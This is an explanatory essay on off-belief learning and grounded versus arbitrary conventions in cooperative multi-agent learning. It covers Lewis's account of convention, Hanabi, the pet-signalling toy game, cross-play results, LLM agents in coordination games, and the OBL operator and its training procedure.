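# Grounded conventions in multi-agent coordination: off-belief learning, related methods and the evidence for robustness

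## Why agents that coordinate well with their training partners fail with new ones

In cooperative multi-agent learning, several programs, or agents, learn to act together towards a common goal. They usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards the actions that earned more. Agents trained together often reach very high scores as a team, but two agents from separate training runs may score close to nothing together, even when the training code was identical. The usual cause is a clash of conventions. A convention is a regularity between partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, as when a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid. Methods for training grounded policies are designed to prevent such clashes by training agents to act on what an action reveals under the rules, without guessing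 why the partner chose it.

### One reward, two points of view

The standard model of coordination is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the simplest case, two agents observe different parts of a hidden environment state and act, then the state changes and both receive the same reward. An agent's action-observation history is everything it has seen and done so far in an episode. A policy assigns each history an action, or a probability for every available action. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state given the history.

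The problem starts with an agent's beliefs. Its history includes its partner's actions, and what it can infer from them depends on how the partner chooses. If a colleague by the window picks up an umbrella, that is evidence of rain only if she doesn't carry one every day. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that the value of a policy from a given history is not well defined until one specifies which policy the players followed to get there. Different assumptions about the partner therefore lead to different beliefs from the same observations, and possibly to different best actions.

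### How self-play settles on a code

In self-play, one learning process controls all the players and adjusts their policies to raise the team's expected reward. The method did very well in chess and Go, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success does not carry over to cooperative games. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable, so each player can follow its part of a different equilibrium and lose nothing. In a cooperative game, players who do this can lower the team's reward.

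A toy game by Hu and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and she can switch on a light or leave it off. Bob sees the light but not the pet, and must guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. (Both players may also bail out, for 1 point in Alice's case and 0.5 in Bob's, and Alice can pay 5 points to let Bob see the pet.)

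At the start of training, the light means nothing. But suppose Alice's untrained network is slightly more likely to switch it on for dogs. Then "dog" is the better guess when the light is on, so Bob learns to guess "dog" more often, which increases Alice's reward for switching the light on for dogs. This loop continues until the code is perfect. If Alice's initial bias had gone the other way, the same loop would have produced the opposite code, with the same score. Which code they learn depends on the random numbers that started the run, called the "seed".

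Here are the possible pairings of two such runs:

| | Bob from run 1 (light on = dog) | Bob from run 2 (light on = cat) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice from run 1 (light on = dog)** | +10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 2 (light on = cat)** | −10 | +10 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal cells, where agents play with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score is the average of the other cells, where agents from separate training runs, usually of the same algorithm, play together. In this table, the self-play score is 10, the best possible, and the cross-play score is −10, the worst possible for a guess. *ConventionPlay* (2026) writes the general version as a matrix with entries X_ij = J(π_i, π_j), where J is the expected total reward when policy i plays with policy j.

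When Hu and colleagues paired agents across ten independent training runs of the real game, about half of the pairings scored +10 and about half scored −10. The average was near zero, less than the one point Alice could have earned by bailing out immediately.

### Lewis on convention

The underlying idea comes from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed conventions in a 1969 book. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account, with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view. Lewis began from coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions to mutual benefit in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they use. Each gets 1 if they pick the same place, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise.

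The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition in full. A regularity R in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if the following holds, and is common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. all members of the group follow R;
2. each member expects the others to follow it too;
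3. the members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity R′, provided that at least all but one did, where nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

Driving on the right is the standard example. It can persist without explicit agreement because a driver who deviates alone will crash. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, since another would also have worked.

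The light code fits Lewis's definition quite well, with the reversed code as R′, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explicitly says that self-play policies acquire regularities in Lewis's sense. The fit is loosest on common knowledge, because nothing in the training requires either network to represent the code it might have learned instead. The philosopher Tyler Burge eased this requirement, arguing that participants need not know of any alternative. On his view, it is enough that the regularity arose by historical accident and that they could have learned an incompatible one, with similar effort, to much the same purpose. The random seed used in training counts as such an accident because it is arbitrary.

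Lewis was also describing conventions within groups, whereas a self-play agent often trains with copies of itself. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have conventions too, in the form of arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. Self-play looks like an artificial version of this, in which the agent gets very good at interpreting its own behavior.

Several of Lewis's later critics argue that arbitrariness also comes in degrees, since some solutions to a coordination problem are much more likely to emerge than others. Highly arbitrary conventions cause the failures between agents that haven't trained together. Such a convention could just as easily have been different, so separately trained agents may pick different ones.

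### Hanabi

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game which Bard and colleagues proposed as a benchmark for AI research. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards and can see the partner's hand but not her own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It starts with 8 hint tokens and 3 lives, and on each turn the active player does one of three things:

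- **Hint.** She spends a token, names a colour or a rank, and points out every card in her partner's hand that matches. The hint must touch at least one card.
- **Discard.** She throws away a card, recovers one token for the team and draws a replacement. She cannot do this while the team has all 8 tokens.
- **Play.** She plays a card, which succeeds if it is the next one its colour needs. If it is not, the team loses the card and a life. Either way she draws a replacement, and a successful 5 recovers a token.

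The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after someone draws the final card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, or zero if the team lost all its lives. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that not every shuffle allows 25. Much of the early research instead gave failed games credit for the cards played before the team lost its last life, so scores under the two rules are not comparable. The choice of rule matters a good deal when agents play with partners they did not train with, because agents that misread each other often lose lives.

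Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: 8 from the initial tokens, up to 17 from tokens recovered by discarding, and 4 from completed stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). The team wants to play 25 cards, and each hint gives only a colour or a rank. Although one hint can touch several cards, there are still too few hints to identify every card in full. Players also have no separate channel for talking. Strong teams therefore use conventions that let their choice of action carry information as well.

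Suppose your partner points to one of your cards and tells you that it is green. The rules guarantee that this card is green and that your other four are not, whether your partner is an expert, a beginner or choosing hints at random. Grounded information is what an observation establishes through the rules of the environment, whatever policy the partner follows. It may be limited. If nobody has played a green card yet, only a green 1 can be played successfully, and if you can see no green cards elsewhere, yours could be any of the ten in the deck. Three of those are 1s, so the play would succeed three times in ten.

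If the two of you have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, you can also infer from the same hint that the card is a 1 and that you should play it. Hu and colleagues use this example in *Off-Belief Learning* to separate information that comes from the rules (the card is green) from information that comes from the agreement (the card is playable). With a partner who made no such agreement and names colours without regard to rank, the play fails seven times in ten, and each failure loses a life.

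A stranger might guess that green means playable. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners in their first game will confidently play a card after a partial hint, because they assume their partner gave it for a reason. Self-play can produce much stranger conventions. In the same study, one agent used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another, from a separate run of the same algorithm, used the different colours to indicate which card to play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a pair in which one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it as "play your second card". Agents of that type averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

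Separate self-play runs do not always learn such different strategies. Bard and colleagues also trained a second algorithm, Rainbow, whose runs converged on nearly the same strategy of mostly hinting ranks, typically to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suspected that this happened because Rainbow's memory reached back only one action, which leaves far fewer strategies to choose from, and because an early phase of exploration gave every run much the same starting point. A good cross-play score therefore does not prove that a policy is grounded, since separate runs can learn the same convention.

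### Two kinds of new partner

Research on unfamiliar partners uses two settings, which differ in what the partner may be. In the first, zero-shot coordination, an agent must coordinate at first meeting with another trained independently by the same agreed method. Hu and colleagues introduced this setting in the 2020 paper with the example of car makers whose autonomous vehicles must deal with one another in novel traffic situations. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out the procedure. The designers first agree on a learning rule but not on details such as random seeds. Each then trains a policy alone, without communicating with the others, and the policies are tested together in cross-play. The designers want a learning rule that produces compatible policies every time.

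In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalized one version of zero-shot coordination, in which the designers share an algorithm but no labels for actions and observations. They found that the optimal solution to this formal problem had to break ties arbitrarily. Since zero-shot coordination is meant to rule out arbitrary choices, they concluded that the formal problem did not capture its aims.

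Ad hoc teamplay is the wider setting, in which an agent must coordinate at first meeting with a partner that may be human or built by any method. Some versions let the agent prepare. Bard and colleagues recommend letting it watch ten games that its future teammates play among themselves. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) objects to the setting when it demands good results with any strong self-play policy, because in Hanabi such policies overlap little with those suited to coordination. This seems fair, since nobody can be expected to guess that a colour hint means "discard your first card". The objection is weaker for human partners, who did not learn the game by self-play and whom designers cannot ask to retrain.

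In 2020, Hu and colleagues defended cross-play as an easy substitute for tests with people, arguing that an agent that cannot work with an agent from another run of its own algorithm is unlikely to work with a human. This argument is a good reason to reject agents that fail in cross-play but a much weaker reason to trust those that pass, as Rainbow's shared habit suggests.

This failure matters because software from different makers increasingly has to work together, and with people, without joint training. Dizdarević and colleagues write that rigid conventions can also be a safety risk when people can't adapt to them. The problem also affects agents that did not learn by self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested LLM agents on nine small coordination problems, including the cat-and-dog game. A Gemini agent playing Alice identified any code as arbitrary, but still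 picked one to avoid losing 5 points by showing Bob the pet, and then justified its choice as "natural".

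## What makes a signal grounded rather than arbitrary

Bob can learn about the pet by seeing it, if Alice gives up some reward to remove the barrier between them, or by inferring it from the light. Seeing the pet works with any Alice, but the inference works only if Alice uses the code he expects. Hu and colleagues formalize this difference by defining the belief a player can hold without knowing how its partner chooses actions.

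### The grounded belief

Write τ for a complete history of the game, including everything that player i cannot see, and τⁱ for player i's own action-observation history. The grounded belief is the probability of each complete history given player i's observations, with nothing inferred from the partner's choice of actions:

B_G(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ) · ∏ₜ P(oₜⁱ | τ) / Σ_τ′ [ P(τ′) · ∏ₜ P(oₜⁱ | τ′) ]

It has three parts:

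- P(τ) is how probable the history was before player i observed anything. In Hanabi this comes from the shuffle.
- P(oₜⁱ | τ) is the probability that player i would observe what it did at step t if τ were the true history, and ∏ₜ multiplies these probabilities over all steps. In Hanabi each one is either 1 or 0, so the product simply strikes out every deal that contradicts a card the player has seen or a hint she has received.
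- The sum below the line adds up the same product for every possible history τ′, so that the beliefs total 1.

This is Bayes' rule with one factor missing. The ordinary belief about a partner who follows a known policy π also weighs how likely that partner was to act as it did:

P(τ | τⁱ, π) = P(τ) · ∏ₜ P(oₜⁱ | τ) · π(aₜ | τₜ⁻ⁱ) / Σ_τ′ [ the same product for τ′ ]

Here τₜ⁻ⁱ is the partner's own history at step t and aₜ is the action it took. Conventions enter through this factor. If Alice switches the light on only for dogs, then π(on | dog) is 1 and π(on | cat) is 0, and the light settles the question. If her choice does not depend on what she privately sees, the factor is the same for both pets and cancels. The grounded belief is therefore exactly right about a partner who ignores its private information, such as one who acts at random. (In Hanabi, a player who picks at random among the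 legal moves falls slightly short of this, because the legal hints depend on the cards in the other player's hand. A given hint is a little more likely when that hand allows few others.)

### The green card again

If no green card has been played or is visible to you, the hint "green" leaves ten possible cards. Three of them are 1s, so the grounded probability that you can play your card is 3/10.

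Now suppose that your partner is r times as likely to give this hint when the card is a 1 as when it is any other green card. The extra factor counts each of the three 1s r times, and the ordinary belief that you hold a 1 becomes 3r / (3r + 7). The true chance depends heavily on the partner, while the grounded belief stays where it was:

| When the partner gives the green hint | True chance that the card is a 1 | Grounded belief |
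|---|---|---|
| Without regard to rank (r = 1) | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Twice as readily for a 1 (r = 2) | 6/13, or about 46% | 3/10 |
| Only if the card is playable | 1 | 3/10 |
| Only for a 5, to mean "keep this" | 0 | 3/10 |

A player who expects "colour means playable" and meets the partner in the last row is certain that her card is playable when it is not. Playing it loses the team a life and its only green 5, so the team can no longer score more than 24. A grounded player would usually wait for a second hint that names the rank, after which she knows the card whoever her partner is. But the second hint uses another turn and another of the team's scarce hint tokens.

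### The optimal grounded policy

To get from beliefs to actions, Hu and colleagues define an optimal grounded policy, π_G, which always takes an action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the hidden state follows the grounded belief and that everyone plays π_G from now on. A player following π_G infers nothing from a partner's past actions beyond what the rules reveal, but expects the partner to use the information she gets as well as a grounded player can.

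In turn-based games of limited length, π_G can be found by solving the last move first and working backwards, so the definition is not circular even though π_G appears in it.

Grounded play doesn't have to be cautious. When the red and green stacks are both at 2, a card that must be either a red 3 or a green 3 is safe to play, even if its holder doesn't know which it is. Hu and colleagues found that their grounded Hanabi agent sometimes gambled late in the game by playing a card it knew nothing about, but only while it had more than one life left.

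### The pet game in full

The pet game is small enough to solve by hand. The cat and the dog are equally likely. As before, using the light doesn't change the score, removing the barrier loses 5 points, bailing earns 1 if Alice does it or 0.5 if Bob does, and Bob's guess earns 10 if right and loses 10 if wrong.

Bob moves last. If he sees only the light, his grounded belief is one half for each pet, because Alice can set the light either way whatever the pet is. Guessing then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he bails for 0.5. If he sees the pet, he guesses correctly and earns 10. Alice can therefore predict that using the light leads to 0.5, while bailing gives 1 and removing the barrier gives 10 − 5 = 5. The optimal grounded policy is to remove the barrier.

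Alice's best move changes if she expects something else of Bob:

| Alice's move | Bob is grounded | Bob shares her light code | Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 0.5 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | −4.83 |
| Bail | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, Bob picks one of his three moves with equal probability, which earns (0.5 + 10 − 10) / 3, or about 0.17, on average, whatever he has seen. Showing him the pet doesn't raise that average, so the best response to a random partner is to bail.

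The middle column shows why self-play ends up using the light. If the light leads Bob to the right guess with probability q, signalling scores 20q − 10 points on average. Once q passes 0.75, that exceeds the 5 points from removing the barrier, and further training only makes the code more reliable. The same formula applies when Alice plays with strangers. If half of them use each of the two possible codes, q is 0.5 and signalling scores 0 on average. Alice should signal only if she is more than 75% sure that the new Bob has learned her code.

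Hu and colleagues ran each of three methods ten times and paired every Alice with every Bob, for 100 pairings per method. Self-play produced the even mix of +10 and −10 described earlier. Off-belief learning, their method for training grounded policies, removed the barrier at its first level and scored +5 both within and across runs. They also tried cognitive hierarchies, in which each new policy is a best response to partners from the levels below, starting from a random policy. The first level bailed, as expected from the last column of the table, and higher levels adopted the incompatible light codes and never learned to remove the barrier.

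At the higher levels of off-belief learning, training runs began to diverge, although in theory each level has a unique policy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training, where small errors grow from one level to the next. Turning on the light without removing the barrier is presumably one such situation, since a first-level Alice almost always removes the barrier. Hu and colleagues suggest addressing the problem with more random policies or stronger regularisation.

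### LLM agents in the same game

LLM agents can produce the same clash without any training runs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gave five models the rules, explained cross-play to them and asked each to write a program for both roles that would score well in it. The programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs from different models were paired. Some models relied on the alphabetical order of the words, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

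The researchers also had models choose a single move from the same position 100 times. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the grounded solution: as Alice they removed the barrier, and as Bob they bailed if they saw only a signal. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, removed the barrier at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. More reasoning made two smaller models worse, because they became more likely to imagine a convention that nobody had agreed on.

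GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of cases, but this fell to about 5% when the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy of itself. The model then behaved as though it shared a convention with its copy, although no such convention existed. It switched the light on for both cats and dogs, so the light carried no information under any code.

Most of this went away when the agents were told to avoid any signal that a different, equivalent one could replace. Four models then played every combination of roles, with five games for each of the 16 pairings, and scored exactly 5 in every game. Without the instruction, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. Five games per pairing is very few, but the constant score shows that the agents removed the barrier every time.

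### Cheap talk and grounded signals

In game theory, the light is cheap talk, a message that carries no penalty and affects the outcome only through how the listener interprets it. Removing the barrier is a grounded signal because it changes what Bob can observe. In the formula, the light leaves P(oₜⁱ | τ) the same for cats and dogs, while removing the barrier makes it 1 for the pet that is there and 0 for the other.

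Giving up points or other resources to send a signal does not make it grounded. If turning on the light also meant losing 5 points, someone who didn't know the code would still learn nothing about the pet from it. In Hanabi, every hint uses one token, and "green" is grounded evidence about colour because the rules forbid false hints.

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a milder version of the same choice. Alice sees a red or blue card, and both players win $5 if Bob names its colour. She can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. If Alice starts out using 1 for blue but Bob treats her numbers as random, his guesses won't depend on them. She eventually learns that the numbers are useless and pays to show the card. Showing it nets $4, compared with an average of $2.50 for a blind guess and $5 for a shared code. Sending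 a number would be better on average only if Bob had more than an 80% chance of guessing correctly from it.

Some signals are neither grounded nor arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which Bob can pull a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Only Alice knows which, and Bob sees whether she jumps before he decides. The rules allow her to jump in both cases, so Bob's grounded belief doesn't change when she does. But a sensible Alice would jump only for a trampoline, and jumping only for a tiger would be absurd. To learn from the jump, Bob has to assume that she is competent, which is much safer than assuming that she has learned the same arbitrary code, such as one that uses a light. A strictly grounded reader ignores both kinds of evidence. Programs from several models solved this game together.

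### Grounded players still communicate

Grounded agents can still communicate deliberately. Alice gives up 5 points solely to inform Bob, because she expects him to use what he sees. Hu and colleagues call this grounded signalling. In Hanabi, a hint does not itself build the stacks, so a grounded player who gives one is also communicating deliberately. Grounding restricts how the listener interprets a message, but the speaker is still free to choose the most useful one.

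This means a grounded player's hints can carry more information than a grounded partner will take from them. Hu and colleagues observed that their grounded agent sometimes hinted a playable card's colour first and sometimes its rank, depending on which hint would give the partner a higher grounded probability of having something to play. A partner who knew this habit could learn from the order of the hints, but a grounded partner doesn't. It is like the reader in the second row of the green-card table, who thinks the chance of success is 30% when it is really 46%.

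Hanabi games show a small effect of this kind. *The Convention Gap* (2026) introduced a measure that compares how often played cards fail with how often they would be expected to fail, judging only by hint content and visible cards. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that the grounded agent's plays failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted. The margin was 1.0 points for cards played right after a colour hint and 3.7 right after a rank hint. This doesn't show that the agent had learned a code, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards would produce such a margin even if the agent ignored that tendency.

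By contrast, cards that no hint had touched failed more often than predicted, by 13.9 points for the newest card in the hand and 9.8 for older ones, although such plays were rare (about 4% of the total). The likely reason is that the partner could see these cards and had chosen not to hint at them, which was a warning that a grounded reader doesn't take into account.

### What grounding costs

When players share a code, grounded players score lower than players who use it. In the pet game, they earn 5 points instead of 10. In two-player Hanabi, the grounded agent of Hu and colleagues averaged 20.92 out of 25 with its training partner, and adding conventions back over three further levels raised the average to 24.10. The grounded score is still strong for an agent that infers nothing from its partner's choices. Grounded agents from separate training runs scored nearly the same together (20.85).

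Using only grounded signals can lose more points when a game gives the players time to build a code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also tested a ten-round version of the pet game, with coloured levers in place of the animals. Revealing the right lever every round guarantees 50 points. But once Bob has guessed and the players have seen the reward, they know what the signal meant and can earn 10 points in every later round, so they can finish with 80 even if the first guess is wrong.

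In this game, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 95.80 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 82.71. When given the instruction against replaceable signals, both models revealed the lever every time and scored exactly 50. The researchers note that a policy from off-belief learning would forgo the same points, because it treats the earlier rounds as if a random partner had played them. They still prefer this failure to one in which agents rely on a brittle code and fail badly.

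Their preference is easier to defend when the partners differ. Without the instruction, programs by different models averaged 25.49 in the ten-round game, about half the score that revealing guarantees. In another small game, which has two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, the same kind of pairing averaged 9.53 out of 10. The models had all matched the letters of the actions to the numbers of the cards in the same order. With the instruction, they avoided the code and averaged 7.10.

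An average score can leave out part of the benefit of grounding. In that last game, a pair that earns 10 four times out of five and 0 otherwise averages 8, the same as a pair that always takes the safe option. But the first pair fails completely a fifth of the time, which may matter much more than the average in a task like driving a car.

### Why a grounded input is not enough

The trouble begins with what Bob infers from the light, but Hu and colleagues warn that giving his network the grounded belief as input and training by self-play as before would not fix it. The agents would still develop conventions, and the grounded belief would lose its meaning.

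Suppose that in the pet game, Bob's network receives only his grounded belief, which can be "cat", "dog" or "fifty-fifty". Alice can't use the light as a code, because Bob's belief is fifty-fifty whether the light is on or off. But she can remove the barrier for dogs and do nothing for cats. Bob's belief is then fifty-fifty only when the pet is a cat, and he learns from his rewards to guess "cat" whenever he has that belief. The team earns 5 with dogs and 10 with cats, for an average of 7.5, compared with 5 if Alice always removes the barrier.

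In another run, Bob could just as easily learn the reverse, that fifty-fifty means "dog". If this Bob plays with the first Alice, they earn 5 with dogs and −10 with cats, an average of −2.5. Both Bobs received a correct grounded belief but used it as a code word. In Hanabi, the belief that your first card is red could come to mean "play your second card" in the same way.

The problem is that Bob's rewards come from games with the actual Alice, where the pet was always a cat when his belief was fifty-fifty. To ground him, training must also score each guess he makes at that belief as if the pet were equally likely to be a cat or a dog, whatever Alice actually saw. Guessing then has an expected reward of 0, so Bob bails for 0.5, and Alice does best by removing the barrier for both pets. Off-belief learning does this by drawing a new hidden state from the belief each time it computes an action's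 value.

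## Training a grounded policy with off-belief learning

In off-belief learning (OBL), an agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had made them. If π₀ picks its moves at random, the agent can infer from past moves only what the rules of the game imply. For future moves, the agent expects everyone to follow π₁, the policy being trained, so it can still count on a competent partner.

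### The OBL operator

Hu and colleagues define the method as an operator, a rule that turns one policy into another. Suppose player i has the action-observation history τⁱ. Let B₀(τ | τⁱ) be the probability of the complete history τ, given τⁱ, if everyone has followed π₀ so far. Let V₁(τ) be the reward the team can expect from τ onwards if everyone follows π₁. The counterfactual value of τⁱ is the average of V₁ under this belief:

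V₀→₁(τⁱ) = Σ_τ B₀(τ | τⁱ) · V₁(τ)

It is counterfactual because it describes a game in which all players switch from π₀ to π₁ at this very moment, which need not happen in any real game. The value of taking a single action a at the same point is

Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ) = Σ_τ B₀(τ | τⁱ) · [ R(τ, a) + Σ_τ′ P(τ′ | τ, a) · V₁(τ′) ]

where R(τ, a) is the immediate reward and P(τ′ | τ, a) is the probability that the game moves on to τ′. The new policy then chooses each action with probability

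π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ) / T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q₀→₁(a′ | τⁱ) / T)

This formula is a softmax, which favours better actions more strongly when the temperature T is lower. If one action is worth 5 points and the only alternative is worth 4, the policy chooses the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at T = 0.1.

The remaining randomness lowers the reward somewhat. Hu and colleagues put the average loss per choice at no more than T/e, or about 0.37T, but their proof contains a slip, and the bound can fail with three or more actions. For example, with values of 10, 8.5 and 8.5 and T = 1, the softmax averages about 9.54, a loss of 0.46. For N actions, the average loss is at most T · ln N. This bound also shrinks to zero as T approaches 0, so the slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusions about that limit.

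V₁ also reflects how the partner will interpret an action, since a partner who follows π₁ will also treat it as a move by π₀. Codes therefore bring no reward, but grounded signals such as removing the barrier still do. The method still relies on this assumption about the partner. Vinitsky points out in a plain-language introduction to the method that no strategy suits every possible partner, since Bob could look at the dog and still say "cat".

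In a cognitive hierarchy, by contrast, a player assumes that its partners play at a lower level in the future as well as in the past. Even in turn-based games with no hidden information, a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves to find the optimal policy. OBL finds it at the first level because its players already assume that everyone will play well later on.

### Why there is only one answer

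Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any base policy and any T above 0, the operator produces exactly one π₁. The theorem covers games that end within a fixed number of moves and in which one player acts at a time.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. A player's history gets longer with every move, so no history can occur twice in a game, and all possible histories can be ordered from latest to earliest. When the game is over, no reward remains and the value is 0. Just before the end, the value of each action depends on the rules, the belief B₀, and what π₁ does afterwards. The base policy determines the belief, and previous steps of the proof determine what π₁ does afterwards. Each action therefore has a single value, and the softmax turns these values into a single set of probabilities. The same reasoning applies one move earlier, and so on back to the opening.

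In self-play this argument fails because a player's beliefs late in the game depend on how its partner chose earlier moves, while the best earlier moves depend on how the other player will respond later. Several solutions can satisfy both conditions, as the two light codes do in the pet game. OBL avoids this circular dependence by taking its beliefs from a policy fixed before training began.

The softmax also matters for uniqueness. If two actions are equally good, an agent that always takes the best one has to break the tie, and separate runs may break it differently. A softmax gives both actions the same probability, which is why the theorem requires T to be above 0.

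Designers who agree on π₀ and T can therefore train separately and still arrive at the same policy, so their agents do as well together as if one designer had trained both. Hu and colleagues note that multi-agent learning rules do not normally have a unique solution, though one would be unremarkable for a single agent.

### Why a random base policy leads to grounded play

According to Theorem 4, π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy as T approaches 0 if the base policy chooses its actions with fixed probabilities or using only information that all players can see.

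Most of the proof follows from the belief formulas in the previous section. If π₀ ignores private information, the factor for the partner's choices is the same for every complete history consistent with the player's observations, so it cancels and B₀ equals the grounded belief. As T approaches 0, the softmax puts all its weight on the actions with the highest value under this belief, as the definition of an optimal grounded policy requires.

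In theory, the details of the base policy don't affect π₁. A random player who hints half the time leads to the same π₁ as one who rarely hints. In a cognitive hierarchy, however, the starting policy can change the final result.

### From the formula to an algorithm

In a very small game, a computer can calculate B₀ for every history and then work backwards to get the action values, as in the proof. Hanabi has too many histories for this, so the values have to be estimated from samples of play.

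In the most direct approach, which Hu and colleagues call Q-OBL, the players follow π₀ up to some step t, switch to π₁, and use the outcome to improve π₁ at step t only. This needs no separate model of beliefs because the hidden cards arose from play under π₀. If a table of values replaces the neural network, the method is guaranteed to converge as long as π₀ gives every action a nonzero probability. But it wastes a lot of play, because random play would almost never reach the positions that good players need to learn about. A player in two-player Hanabi can have up to 20 legal moves (five plays, five discards, five colour hints and five rank hints), so a random team may produce a given sequence of ten moves as rarely as once in 20¹⁰ games, or about ten trillion.

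For this reason, Hu and colleagues in practice use a second version called learned-belief OBL. It takes histories from games played by the policy being trained and uses a separate network, the belief model, to interpret them as if π₀ had played.

Training the belief model starts with games played by the base policy. The program records each player's true hand and everything that player saw, and the model learns to predict the hand from that history. Vinitsky explains that such a model only has to predict the private part of the game state, which in Hanabi is the player's own five cards, because the public part is already known.

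The model predicts these cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest, and takes its earlier predictions into account. This matters because the cards are not independent. If a player knows that two of her cards are 5s, they can't both be green, since the deck has only one green 5. A model that predicted each card separately might still draw that hand. For a hand of n cards h₁ to hₙ, the training loss is

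L = − Σₖ log p(hₖ | τⁱ, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the cards the player actually held.

**The policy.** Once the belief model has converged, the policy network learns to estimate the value of each action. It does so in the following steps:

1. Two agents play a real game with the current π₁, plus some random moves for exploration. The player whose turn it is chooses an action aₜ.
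2. The belief model draws a hand for her. Swapping her real hand for this one gives a fictitious game that looks exactly the same to her.
3. The program applies aₜ to both the real and the fictitious game.
4. In the fictitious game, the partner replies using the current π₁, and what it sees now includes the fictitious hand.
5. The rewards from these two moves, plus the estimated value of the player's best action on her next turn, become the learning target for aₜ.
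6. The program drops the fictitious game. The real game continues, and the other player goes through the same steps on its turn.

Hu and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 a fictitious transition. The network's loss over a whole game is

L(θ) = ½ Σₜ [ r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max_a Q_θ̂(a | τ′ₜ₊₂) − Q_θ(aₜ | τₜ) ]²

Primes mark quantities from the fictitious game, θ is the network's weights, and θ̂ is a slightly older copy, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. The update uses the history τₜ and the action aₜ from the real game, but none of its rewards.

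In the green card example, the partner might drift during training into hinting "green" only when the card is playable. Playing a green card after this hint would then always succeed in the real games, and ordinary self-play would soon turn the habit into a convention. In the fictitious games, however, the belief model draws a green 1 only three times in ten, so the play fails the other seven times. The network therefore learns the grounded value, whatever the partner's habit. The partner in turn learns to value its hints only by what a grounded player will do with them.

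### Stored targets and public memory

The network is recurrent, so it reads a game step by step and carries a memory forward. In ordinary training, one pass through a recorded game gives the learning targets for all its steps. In OBL, each step has its own fictitious branch, so recomputing every branch each time would take far more computation.

Hu and colleagues instead compute each target while the agents are playing and store it with the recorded game. A stored target can go out of date as the network improves. They still found training fairly stable, because new games came in fast enough that the program used each one only four or five times on average before discarding it.

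The partner's memory creates a further difficulty. In the fictitious game, the partner sees a fictitious hand in place of the player's real one. If its memory were built from private observations, it would still reflect the real hand, and the program would have to replay the whole game with the fictitious cards to correct it. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building the memory only from public information, such as hints, discards and the stacks. The memory is then the same in both games, so the program only has to swap the current private observation.

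The hardware needs were moderate. The researchers ran 80 processes, each with 80 games, on 40 processor cores, and used three graphics cards for the policy and one or two more for the belief model.

Fictitious transitions are also useful outside cooperative games. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) studies a learner trained in environments that a teacher program chooses. If the teacher favours certain values of a hidden setting, the learner may come to act as if those values were more common in general. The paper's method, SAMPLR, uses fictitious transitions in which the hidden settings follow their true distribution. These are equivalent to those in OBL, with the teacher's choices in place of a partner's past actions.

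### Choosing the base policy

Theorem 4 implies that a base policy that always discards its oldest card should do as well as any other that ignores private information. But such a policy never gives a hint, so the belief formula is undefined for any history that contains one, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. A belief model trained on that policy's games would also have no examples of hints.

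If a policy hints very rarely, it avoids the division by zero but still gives the model few examples. Hu and colleagues therefore want the games to be as varied as possible, so they use a base policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

### Simultaneous moves
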